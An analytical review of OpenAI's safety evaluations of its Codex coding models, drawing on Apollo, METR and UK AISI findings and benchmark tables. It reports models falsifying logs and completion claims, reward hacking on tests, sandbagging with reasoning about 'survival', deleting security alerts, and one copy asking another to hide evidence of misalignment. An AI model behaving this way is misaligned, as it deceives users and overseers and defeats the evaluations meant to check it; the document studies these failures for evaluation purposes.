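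Falsified completion is fairly clearly connected to reward hacking, because a false report of success can earn the same reward as real success. The connection to sandbagging is less obvious, since sandbagging lowers the score. OpenAI does not explain Apollo's reasoning, but one guess is that a model trained hard on scored tasks learns to look for whatever result the situation favours, and so would aim for a low score if a test made that advantageous.

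### Apollo's figures for GPT-5 and o3

Apollo Research published far more detail about GPT-5. Apollo averaged the rate of covert actions over 24 test environments and described one of them, about falsified logs, at length. In that test, the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. Apollo ran the test with an ordinary statement of the model's goal and with a stronger one telling the model, roughly, that nothing else mattered.

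| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average covert-action rate | 5.12% | 2.46% | 28.36% |
| False value reported, ordinary goal | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| False value reported, strong goal | 1% | 21% | 99% |
| Maintained the falsehood when audited, strong goal | 1% | 18% | 99% |

The helpful-only model, a version of GPT-5 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, acted covertly more than ten times as often as the normal version. Differences in training can therefore change the rate greatly, so further training on code could plausibly change it too.

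In one run, GPT-5 made up a backup refrigerator and a temperature for it. When it deceived under the strong goal, it had typically first reasoned explicitly that the goal overrode its usual honesty.

GPT-5 was about half as deceptive as o3 on average, but much more deceptive about logs. Apollo's exceptions for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could likewise be real differences in a few situations that do not make the model less honest in general.

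The average also depends heavily on how Apollo defines deception. When Apollo adopted the stricter definition for its impossible coding task, the deception rate on that task fell by about 55 percentage points. If all 24 environments were weighted equally, that change alone would lower the average by about 2.3 points, almost as much as the 2.46% that remained. The task is also similar to the failure Apollo later highlighted in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It is hard to judge how serious the increase was without knowing which definition Apollo used for falsified completion in November.

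Another difficulty is that GPT-5 often reasoned about the test itself. In 48% of samples it considered how the environment would grade it or what behaviour would earn a reward, and in 14% it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in use. Within most environments, however, it found no significant relationship between awareness of the test and deception. An early analysis had found less deception in samples with more awareness, but with better graders, Apollo found that differences between environments explained this pattern.

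OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 showed similar rates of evaluation awareness. This awareness therefore probably affects both models' scores, though not necessarily equally.

### METR's count of reward hacks

METR states in its report that it "did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max". It examined whether further development of such models over the next six months might lead to AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown, and judged both unlikely.

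METR mainly measured the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a little above GPT-5's time horizon. METR checked for reward hacking first, because a model that cheats on a long task can appear more capable than it is.

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to examine 385 runs of software and AI research tasks. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff read these and confirmed 14 as reward hacks, or about 4% of all runs. METR counted the 14 as failures, which reduced the model's time horizon. It would otherwise have been about 3 hours 48 minutes.

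If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be roughly 2% to 6%. But METR ran many tasks more than once, and a task with an easy loophole may produce several hacks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The monitor caught 95% of a collection of reward hacks by other models, so missed cases are unlikely to change the count much. But it might do worse with a kind of hack that nobody had seen before.

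METR also rescored a run only if the cheating was unambiguous and made the attempt look successful, so the 4% figure leaves out ambiguous cases and failed attempts to cheat.

The figure also isn't a rate for everyday use of Codex, because METR chose its tasks to measure ability and ran them in its own scaffolding. When METR tried the Codex program instead, the model did much worse, with an estimated time horizon of less than an hour. METR suspects that Codex suits different workflows from those METR's tasks require. It gives no separate count of reward hacks in Codex.

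In its summary in the November card, OpenAI mentions reward hacking only to report that METR did not think its scoring had unfairly penalised the model. The summary omits the 14 confirmed cases in METR's report. METR gives no matching count for GPT-5, so the 4% figure cannot show whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated more than GPT-5 did.

#### What counts as cheating

Cheating is harder to distinguish from skill in OpenAI's hacking exercises. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed an exercise involving a leaked access token partly by exploiting an unintended misconfiguration. OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.2 that the model failed the exercise after it was fixed.

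A later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, found a key in a log during another exercise and used it to delete the security alerts it had triggered. OpenAI described this as realistic but unintended. After OpenAI removed the loophole, the model kept trying similar methods. A real intruder would look for such opportunities, so this behaviour is weaker evidence about the model's honesty than a reward hack in an ordinary programming task would be.

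### Staged dilemmas and sandbagging

METR also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three staged scenarios from Agentic Misalignment, a set that gives a model a reason to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die.

In the last of these, the model plays an AI called Alex, instructed to promote American interests. An executive named Kyle is about to delete Alex and replace it with an AI that does not share that goal. Kyle then becomes trapped in a life-threatening situation, and Alex can cancel the emergency services.

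GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not take the harmful action in any of the 30 runs. METR had obtained the same result with GPT-5. In one run, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote in its reasoning that the deletion might stop if Kyle were incapacitated, but it did not cancel the call for help.

Both models scored zero, so the test could not show any difference between them. The number of runs was also small. By the calculation used earlier for perfect scores, the underlying rate could be almost 10% even with zero in 30 runs. For each dilemma, which had ten runs, it could be as high as about 26%.

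The dilemmas were also part of METR's check for sandbagging. METR examined the model's reasoning in 81 transcripts from two versions of the model:

- 30 runs of the dilemmas, all of which people read;
- 20 runs from Subversion Strategy Evals, another set of test scenarios;
- 31 runs of AI research tasks, 11 of them by an early version of the model.

For the last two groups, METR again used a monitor based on GPT-5. It flagged seven runs as possible sandbagging, but METR read them and judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some real cases. METR drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample.

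This result is consistent with Apollo's finding of elevated sandbagging in specific tasks. A model sandbags strategically only when it has a reason to do badly. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5, doing badly was a way to avoid losing capabilities, but an ordinary research task gives a model no obvious reason to fail. METR might therefore see no sandbagging from a model that readily sandbags when a low score helps it.

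METR's method works only if the model writes its intentions down. Earlier research by METR (2025) gave some support for this assumption. When models used clues that they could use only by reasoning about them, their reasoning almost always contained enough evidence for an automated monitor to detect it. But deliberately giving a wrong answer to an easy question may take much less reasoning, and so leave less evidence.

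Some of the reasoning was also hard to interpret. METR found odd wording, such as "code illusions" when the model was considering whether a solution might be invalid. METR had seen similar language from GPT-5 and found limited evidence that the new model used it less often.

### The limits of METR's evidence

METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when METR was testing it. A model that recognised the test could deliberately underperform, or decline to let Kyle die because it knew that nobody was in danger. METR found no direct evidence of underperformance, but acknowledged that it might have missed it.

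METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The second assurance is especially important for the sandbagging check, because 81 clean transcripts would be very weak evidence if training had taught the model to keep misaligned thoughts out of its reasoning.

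METR worked on a tight schedule, receiving its first version of the model on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. Two days later, it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. The published results date from after the bug warning, except where METR refers to the early version.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's report. METR said that both sides informally understood the review was meant to catch confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

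The main published account of Apollo's findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is OpenAI's own paragraph in the system card, so outsiders can't check the numbers or how OpenAI condensed them. METR published its methods and counts, so readers can calculate a confidence interval for its 4% figure.

### Did coding training make the model less honest?

The exceptions Apollo found are plausibly real, and coding training plausibly contributed to them. RL can strengthen false reports of success, which Codex often made in OpenAI's early testing, and falsified completion is one of the two behaviours that Apollo found elevated. Apollo also reported in a July 2026 paper that production RL increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader will reward. This finding supports the explanation, although it does not come from tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

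Chance is a serious alternative, because Apollo ran many tests and OpenAI singled out the exceptions. Suppose Apollo compared two equally honest models in 24 independent environments, and called a rate elevated if chance would produce such an increase only one time in 20. The probability of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

or 71%. Whether noise could explain the actual exceptions depends on their size. Apollo's analysis of GPT-5's awareness used 3,110 samples from 22 environments, or about 140 per environment. With 140 samples for each model, rates of 3% and 6% in one environment would differ by only about 1.2 standard errors. Rates of 3% and 21% would be much too far apart to blame on chance.

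The similar overall rates do not rule out a large change in a single environment. If deception rose by 20 percentage points in one of 24 environments and stayed the same in the others, the average would rise by about 0.8 points.

Even if the exceptions are real, the comparison with GPT-5 can't show that coding training caused them, because OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an unnamed update that may have caused them instead. Testing the effect of coding training would mean running the same Apollo tasks on the updated model before and after its Codex training.

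The closest evidence is indirect. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that Apollo had found GPT-5.2 Thinking broadly comparable to both GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its capability and propensity for scheming. This suggests no large overall gap between the general model and November's Codex model. GPT-5.2 Thinking also occasionally feigned task completion and sometimes strategically underperformed when the test gave it an explicit goal, so neither behaviour is unique to models trained for coding.

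The exceptions Apollo found are weak evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was less honest than GPT-5 in some situations, and weaker evidence that coding training caused the difference. They better support repeating the test OpenAI used on codex-1 for false claims of having completed a task, since Apollo found a possible problem in that area.

#### The UK study of GPT-5

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The only OpenAI model tested was GPT-5, the parent of GPT-5-Codex.

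The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company. Their tasks included generating training data for another model and choosing monitors for it, and each task gave them a chance to do the work badly on purpose. Sometimes the model they were changing was supposedly their own. A separate language model played the user and supplied the results of the models' commands.

An automated judge flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. Researchers read a subset of these and found no real sabotage, mainly because the models had given reasonable justifications for suboptimal choices. GPT-5 rarely refused the work, whereas two of the Anthropic models often did.

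The evidence for GPT-5 is more limited than for the other models because Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning. GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility of a test, but it wrote little while using its tools, so the researchers had less to examine. The test environment imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is not where GPT-5 normally works. The researchers also caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

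This is some reassurance about the parent model's behaviour in high-stakes research. It is little evidence about ordinary dishonesty, since a model that would never sabotage safety research might still claim to have run a test it skipped. Souly and colleagues did not test any Codex model, so their study cannot show what the coding training changed.

### Apollo's results for the next two Codex models

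OpenAI included no section on Apollo in its December addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex. Two months later, in the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it reported that the new model's rates of covert deception were low but not zero, and comparable to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo defines a covert action as strategically misrepresenting, omitting or concealing information that users or developers would consider important. As in November, OpenAI did not publish the rates themselves.

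OpenAI did publish scores for sabotage ability. Apollo explicitly instructed each model to compromise another model through further training, for example by inserting a backdoor or making it deliberately underperform. Apollo allowed ten attempts at each task and averaged the best scores across tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 0.75 out of 1, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.66 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88. GPT-5.3-Codex also did better than human machine-learning practitioners.

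A higher score here means the model is better at doing damage when told to, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex's identical score of 0.88 on destructive actions measured how well it avoided damage. The sabotage test does not show whether a model would do damage without being told to, or whether it could hide the sabotage from people watching for it. But Apollo noted that the increase may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model being unable to commit sabotage.

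These scores also include a comparison of a Codex model with its parent, which the November card lacked. GPT-5.2-Codex was somewhat less able than GPT-5.2 to carry out the sabotage tasks. This result doesn't show which of the two was more inclined to deceive.

More troubling, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, deliberately doing badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when the test had given it no goal that would explain this. In some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A model that hides its knowledge could seem safer than it is in tests of dangerous capabilities. In biology the immediate effect was limited because OpenAI was already applying its safeguards for highly capable models.

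GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning may also have been harder to read. About 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context, so a careful reader could still follow many of these passages.

### METR on GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, cheating had become frequent enough to undermine METR's main measurement. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task prohibited. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same standard agent program. In one task, Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

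METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the estimate by about an hour. METR cautioned that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. As in November, METR focused on capability rather than alignment, and OpenAI had the right to review the report.

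METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, and because OpenAI had detected and shared incidents from its own use of the model. In some of those incidents, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer such faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It said ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

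## Results on tests shared with the parent models

The tables in OpenAI's three Codex documents compare a Codex model with a general model only on refusing forbidden content, resisting jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat those refusals) and, in November, responding to forbidden requests that include images. The tables on malicious software, prompt injection and destructive actions don't include a parent model.

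All of the shared tests use a chat format. The model writes a reply, and a second language model grades it against OpenAI's policy.

### What the scores count

The main measure is not_unsafe. OpenAI (2024) defined it in the system card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, as a check that the model produced nothing unsafe under company policy. A score of 0.95 means that 5 in 100 replies contained something unsafe. Refusals and helpful answers that stay within the policy both pass.

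As on the malware tests, a model that refused everything would score a perfect 1 on not_unsafe. To detect excessive refusal, OpenAI also measured not_overrefuse, the share of harmless requests that a model complied with, such as a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. In April 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 0.84 for o3, which means it refused about one harmless request in six. None of the three Codex documents includes this measure, so a Codex model that matched its parent on not_unsafe could have done so by refusing more often.

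The May addendum used OpenAI's older Standard evaluations, which were already too easy to distinguish between good models. For threatening hate speech, for example, OpenAI had found that o3 scored a perfect 1 on the Standard evaluation but gave unsafe replies to 18% of requests on the harder Challenging evaluation. OpenAI published no Challenging scores for codex-1.

For the September and November documents, OpenAI switched to its Production Benchmarks, which it built around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as "highly multi-turn" and closer to real use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), they are typically very long conversations in which a past model has already misbehaved. The model under test has to stop a pattern of misbehavior that it appears to have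 started.

OpenAI warns that failure rates on these tests do not represent average use. It has published little else about what the tests contain. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 addendum offers "vanishingly little detail" beyond the category names. OpenAI still used the benchmarks in its 2026 card for GPT-5.5 and gave the same warning.

All three documents report results on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark. OpenAI inserts a known jailbreak into a forbidden request and has the usual grader judge the reply. The May addendum reports a version of the score called goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request. If 3 of 30 jailbreaks work on a request, the ordinary average is 0.90, but goodness@0.1 is 0 because those three are the most effective tenth.

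The table counts the categories in which the Codex model scored higher than, the same as, or lower than the general model.

| Models compared | Forbidden content (higher / same / lower) | StrongReject | Image inputs (higher / same / lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 and o3 | 0 / 7 / 6 | 0.98 against 0.97 | – |
| GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 | 7 / 0 / 4 | Lower in 3 of 4 groups, same in 1 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.1 Thinking | 10 / 2 / 1 | 0.967 for both | 4 / 1 / 1 |

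### codex-1 and o3

Codex-1 did not score higher than o3 in any of the 13 content categories. OpenAI reported a perfect score for o3 in 11 of them, so codex-1 could have scored higher in only two.

codex-1 scored slightly lower than o3 in six categories. The largest difference was in one of the two personal-data categories, where codex-1 scored 0.96 and o3 scored 1. Across all 13 categories, codex-1 averaged about one percentage point lower. OpenAI did not give category sizes in the addendum, but it had noted in April that the extremist propaganda category contained only 30 prompts. In a category of 25 prompts, a single bad reply would account for the whole 0.04 difference.

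With 100 prompts, the same gap would mean four bad replies from codex-1 and none from o3. If the two models were equally safe, all four would come from codex-1 by chance about 6% of the time. Codex-1 scored below o3 six times and never above it, which could reflect a slight real loss of o3's refusal training, but nothing close to a collapse.

On StrongReject, codex-1 scored 0.01 higher than o3, a difference too small to interpret without a sample size. In its comparison with codex-1, OpenAI labels o3's score of 0.97 as goodness@0.1, but the o3 card labels the same number as plain not_unsafe. Either the two measures happened to give the same score or one of the labels is wrong.

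### GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5 and o3

GPT-5-Codex scored about as well as GPT-5 in the September comparison. Its largest gain was on non-violent illicit requests (0.858 against GPT-5's 0.79), and its largest drops were on harassment (0.719 against 0.755) and instructions for self-harm (0.919 against 0.955). OpenAI wrote that the lower scores "represent natural noise in the evaluation".

OpenAI's explanation that the losses are noise is plausible. If the two models were equally safe and each category were a coin toss, one of them would win at least 7 of the 11 more than half the time. But noise would explain the gains as well, and OpenAI mentioned it only for the losses. It also didn't publish the number of conversations, so readers can't check the explanation. For example, GPT-5-Codex failed 8.1% of the time on self-harm instructions and GPT-5 failed 4.5%. That gap would reach two standard errors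 with about 360 conversations per model.

On StrongReject, GPT-5-Codex tied with GPT-5 on sexual content and scored 0.002 to 0.006 lower in the other three groups. Both models scored above 0.99 in all four groups.

OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5-Codex "overperforms OpenAI o3 on all baseline safety evals". Its own tables contradict this in two places:

- On sexual content involving minors, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.945 and o3 scored 0.957.
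- On jailbreaks involving abuse, disinformation and hate, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.993 and o3 scored 0.995.

The claim appears under the heading for forbidden content, so OpenAI may not have meant it to cover jailbreaks. The claim is still wrong about the category on minors.

GPT-5-Codex beat o3 on 13 of the 15 scores, so "almost all" would have been accurate. The differences on the other two are small enough to be noise, but so are some of the wins. GPT-5-Codex led o3 by only 0.019 on exploitative sexual content, about half the size of a loss to GPT-5 that OpenAI dismissed. Its lead was large on other tests, such as threatening hate speech, where it scored 0.859 against o3's 0.677. GPT-5 scored 0.822 on that test, so most of the improvement came with the newer parent model rather than the coding training.

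### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.1

In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored better than GPT-5.1 Thinking in 10 of 13 categories and worse in one. If the categories were independent, two equally safe models would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. OpenAI described the Codex model as generally on par with GPT-5.1 Thinking or better.

Part of the Max model's advantage comes from comparing it with GPT-5.1 Thinking. In a document published six days earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-5.1 Thinking was slightly worse than GPT-5 on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. The Max model scored 0.082 higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, but only 0.014 higher than GPT-5 had in the earlier document. On hate, it led GPT-5.1 Thinking by 0.050 and GPT-5 by 0.006.

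Both models scored a perfect 1.000 on extremism and personal data. The personal-data result is probably weak evidence, because the test set appears to be very small. Every personal-data score in OpenAI's documents from November and December is 1.000, 0.966 or 0.931, which are the scores that a set of 29 conversations would give with zero, one or two failures. If the set is that small, a model with a true failure rate of almost 10% could still plausibly pass every conversation.

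On image inputs, the Max model scored lower than GPT-5.1 Thinking only on extremism, by 0.007. Its largest gain was on self-harm, where it scored 0.960 to GPT-5.1 Thinking's 0.936. OpenAI later reviewed GPT-5.2's failures on that test by hand and found that the grader had marked some acceptable replies as unsafe, so small differences there may come from the grader.

#### The lower mental-health score

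The exception in November was mental health, where the Max model scored 0.519 and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684. The Max model gave an unacceptable reply in nearly half the conversations. The gap between the two models' scores was the largest in either direction in the November table, and OpenAI did not discuss it.

The test covers conversations in which the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, and OpenAI checks whether the model's reply breaks its policies for those situations. In an invented example, a user writes that a radio presenter is sending him coded orders. A model that helped him decode the next broadcast would presumably fail. A separate test on emotional reliance covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and the Max model did better on it than GPT-5.1 Thinking (0.917 against 0.785).

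The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in the mental-health test, but another model scored 0.995 on it in December. If OpenAI counted each conversation once, as a pass or a fail, that score requires at least 182 conversations, because one failure in a smaller set would give a lower score. With 182 conversations per model, the November gap is about 3.3 standard errors.

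But a month later, OpenAI published different figures for the same model. The Max model's mental-health score had risen to 0.597 and its emotional-reliance score had fallen to 0.826, while its ten other scores in the table had not changed since November. OpenAI did not explain the changes, though it had warned in October that these two tests were new and might evolve. The revised mental-health score is about 1.7 standard errors below GPT-5.1 Thinking's, which remained at 0.684.

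Even if the gap is real, coding training may not be the cause. Targeted training can greatly raise scores on this test. According to OpenAI, an update developed with more than 170 mental-health experts raised the score of ChatGPT's default model from 0.273 to 0.926. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.466 in November, below the Max model. OpenAI built the Max model on an unnamed update, which may have had less of this training than GPT-5.1 Thinking.

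The next Codex model's score supports that reading. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.896, close to the 0.915 of its parent, GPT-5.2 Thinking. Further training on code evidently does not have to lower a model's score much on this test.

OpenAI does not offer the Max model in any general chat product, which limits how many people the low score could affect. But people still talk to the model when they use it for programming, and someone in a manic episode might spend long nights building software with it.

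### Why the scores do not form a trend

On harassment, codex-1 scored 0.98, GPT-5-Codex 0.719 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.829. The codex-1 score is not directly comparable with the other two, because OpenAI replaced the test between its May and September documents. That change lowered o3's score from 0.99 to 0.666.

Tests with the same name may also differ. The table shows how much OpenAI's published scores for a single model changed from one document to the next.

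| Model | Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Harassment | 0.99 (May, Standard) | 0.666 (September, Production Benchmarks) |
| GPT-5 | Personal data, Production Benchmarks | 0.877 (September) | 0.966 (November) |
| GPT-5 | StrongReject | 0.995 to 0.999 (September, four groups) | 0.974 (November, overall) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Mental health, Production Benchmarks | 0.519 (November) | 0.597 (December) |

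GPT-5's gain of 0.089 on personal data is larger than any difference between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 in September. OpenAI noted in December that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of released models and that the evaluations vary somewhat. The categories also changed, from two for hate and none for mental health in the September table to one for each in the November table.

In September, OpenAI reported GPT-5's StrongReject results as four group scores. In November, it reported one overall score, which was lower than all four. An overall score can't be lower than the score of every group within it, so the test, the model or both must have changed. In December, OpenAI said that it had removed examples that all its models, even the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. Removing them would lower every model's score, and OpenAI may already have done so by November.

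### Refusals in chat and conduct in code

Comparing models within one table avoids most of these problems, and all three tables suggest that the Codex models kept most of the general models' refusal training. The tests could have revealed a serious loss of that training. For example, on the November version of StrongReject, OpenAI reported a score of 0.967 for both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.1 Thinking, but only 0.683 for the August version of GPT-5 Instant.

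However, the scores do not isolate the effect of training on coding. OpenAI reports that codex-1 also had safety training, which covered harms both within and outside coding. If the coding training had weakened the model's refusals, the safety training could have restored them before OpenAI ran the tests.

GPT-5.2-Codex appears to refuse forbidden content and resist jailbreaks less reliably than its parent, GPT-5.2 Thinking. In December, OpenAI compared the two on cyber abuse, but on forbidden content and jailbreaks it compared GPT-5.2-Codex only with the Max model. The parent's card, published a week earlier, covers almost the same content categories. GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower than its parent in 9 of the 11 matching categories. On StrongReject, a jailbreak test, it scored 0.933 against the parent's 0.975, so it gave in more than twice as often, unless OpenAI changed the test during that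 week. OpenAI noted the drop from the Max model's 0.967 and called the result acceptable for a model that it did not expect people to use for chat.

The good scores are also limited evidence, for the same reason. In November, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe these chat tests reflected the real-world risk of a coding model. A refusal test gives the model a request it should reject and grades its written reply. But when an agent overwrites a colleague's edits or claims to have run a test that it didn't, the request was usually harmless, and the damage came from what the agent did while carrying it out.

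OpenAI's results for its general models show that the two kinds of behaviour can move in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 Thinking beat GPT-5.1 Thinking in 10 of 11 content categories and tied in the other, but the rate of deception on coding tasks designed to be impossible rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. OpenAI considered some of the new failures arguably benign. When the task did not match the repository, the model tended to write the missing codebase from scratch, which OpenAI regarded as a good-faith attempt to do what the user asked.

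## Behaviours the documents do not report

OpenAI published more scores for how its Codex models reply in a chat than for how they behave while coding. In May, OpenAI reported 14 chat scores for codex-1 and 4 that are specific to coding. For GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI reported 15 and 2, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI reported 20 and 3. (These counts leave out the tests of dangerous capabilities.)

In the table, "measured" means OpenAI published a result for the behaviour. "Described" means it mentioned the behaviour without giving a number, whether as a risk, a training aim or an outside tester's finding.

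| Behaviour | codex-1 (May) | GPT-5-Codex (September) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing forbidden content and resisting jailbreaks in chat | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Refusing to write malicious software: golden set | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Refusing to write malicious software: synthetic benchmark | Measured | Absent | Absent |
| Ignoring prompt injections | Measured | Measured | Measured |
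| False completion claims | Measured | Absent | Described |
| Destructive actions | Described | Described | Measured |
| Excessive refusal | Described | Described | Described |
| Writing insecure code | Described | Absent | Absent |
| Leaking credentials or using licence-restricted code | Absent | Described | Described |
| Keeping to the user's instructions | Described | Described | Absent |
| Tampering with tests | Absent | Absent | Absent |
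| Reward hacking in general | Absent | Absent | Described |
| Scheming and sandbagging | Absent | Absent | Described |
| Giving up on tasks the model could do | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Hallucinated facts | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Readability of the model's reasoning | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### Missing from the document, or never tested

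OpenAI may have tested internally for a behaviour marked "absent". In the February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was showing only a subset of its tests on forbidden content. The same card includes Apollo's results for GPT-5.2-Codex, although that model's own addendum doesn't mention Apollo. Apollo may have finished testing after the addendum came out, but someone reading the addendum in December could easily have concluded that nobody had tested the model for deception.

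In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had begun monitoring the models its own staff use five months earlier, around September 2025. The work grew out of its monitoring of GPT-5's reasoning for deception, and by February it covered all internal use of Codex in standard agent programs. OpenAI therefore probably had some evidence by November 2025 of how Codex models behaved in daily work, but the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes none of it. Even in February, OpenAI published only its conclusion that the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment in GPT-5.3-Codex.

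For tampering with tests, the three documents give no indication either way.

### Tests that OpenAI reported once

In May, OpenAI reported results from its test for false completion claims and its synthetic malware benchmark, then stopped reporting them without explanation. Codex-1 had scored 0.97 on the malware benchmark, so OpenAI may have decided that the benchmark left too little room to measure improvement. That can't explain why OpenAI dropped the other test, which codex-1 still failed 15% of the time.

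OpenAI organised its May addendum around four risks specific to Codex: harmful tasks, prompt injection, coding mistakes and false claims of completion. In September, it dropped the test for false claims of completion and wrote sections only on harmful tasks and prompt injection. In November, it added a section on destructive actions but mentioned false completion only in the paragraph on Apollo's findings.

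OpenAI could probably have repeated the test in November with little effort. The synthetic samples already existed, and OpenAI still had GPT-5-Codex, since it ran the new destructive-action test on that model.

A repeat could also have included solvable tasks, to check whether honesty training makes a model give up too soon. Irregular, an AI security company that tests models for OpenAI, later saw signs of this problem. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.3-Codex stopped without solving one of Irregular's hacking challenges, it had often asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions. Some of those challenges may have been beyond its ability, and OpenAI gave no count.

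### Behaviours measured only in general models

OpenAI tested o3 for hallucination and GPT-5 for hallucination, sycophancy and deception, but published no such results for the Codex models made from them. It published a deception rate for GPT-5.1 Thinking in December 2025, but none for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Deception is the most serious of the three omissions because OpenAI's tests for it included coding tasks with obstacles that made them impossible to complete, and OpenAI could have given the same tasks to GPT-5-Codex.

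Sycophancy and hallucination matter less in coding, but they do occur. A developer who blames a bug on the wrong file needs an agent that will disagree. An agent that invents the name of a software package will usually cause only an error, but an attacker who guesses the name can publish malware under it.

The three 2025 documents contain no check on whether the model's reasoning is readable. This matters because OpenAI looks for deception partly by having a monitor read that reasoning, and coding training could make it harder to follow. METR and Apollo both noticed odd language in Codex models' reasoning.

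### Risks named without a score

In May, OpenAI wrote that Codex could make mistakes "such as writing buggy or insecure code", but it did not report how often codex-1's code was insecure.

Suppose a developer asks for a page where customers can look up their orders by name. The agent builds the database query by pasting in whatever the customer types. The tests all pass because they use ordinary names. Once the page is live, an attacker types a database command in place of a name and reads everyone's orders.

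The sandbox can't prevent the harm, because it happens later, on the shop's own server. The developer's review is the only protection left, and it could miss the problem because the code looks as though it works.

OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could find and exploit flaws in web applications, using 34 challenges from the CVE-Bench benchmark, but published nothing on how often the model introduces such flaws into code it writes. A model that can find a flaw when asked to search for one may still write the same flaw when asked for a quick feature.

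Excessive refusal is another risk that OpenAI named in all three documents but never scored.

OpenAI warned in September that an agent with internet access might leak credentials or use code whose licence restricts copying, but it reported no measurements of either risk. Neither the tests nor the sandbox would detect a licensing problem, and a company could face a legal claim over the code long after the agent had finished.

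### Missing details of method

In November, OpenAI described its methods for testing dangerous capabilities in some detail. It reported using 350 questions on virology and 108 on laboratory protocols, and said that 19 scientists with PhDs had set the human baseline for the protocol questions. It named the model that graded one set of answers and had checked how well that model agreed with a biosecurity expert. It also gave the number of attempts for the hacking exercises and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before answering, for a test of replicating research papers.

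For the tests on malicious software, prompt injection and destructive actions in the same document, OpenAI did not report the number of cases or an error margin, and it did not identify the grader. It also did not publish the system message, reasoning effort or sandbox settings it used.

OpenAI published destructive-action scores for months before disclosing that it had used extra prompting, which may account for part of those scores.

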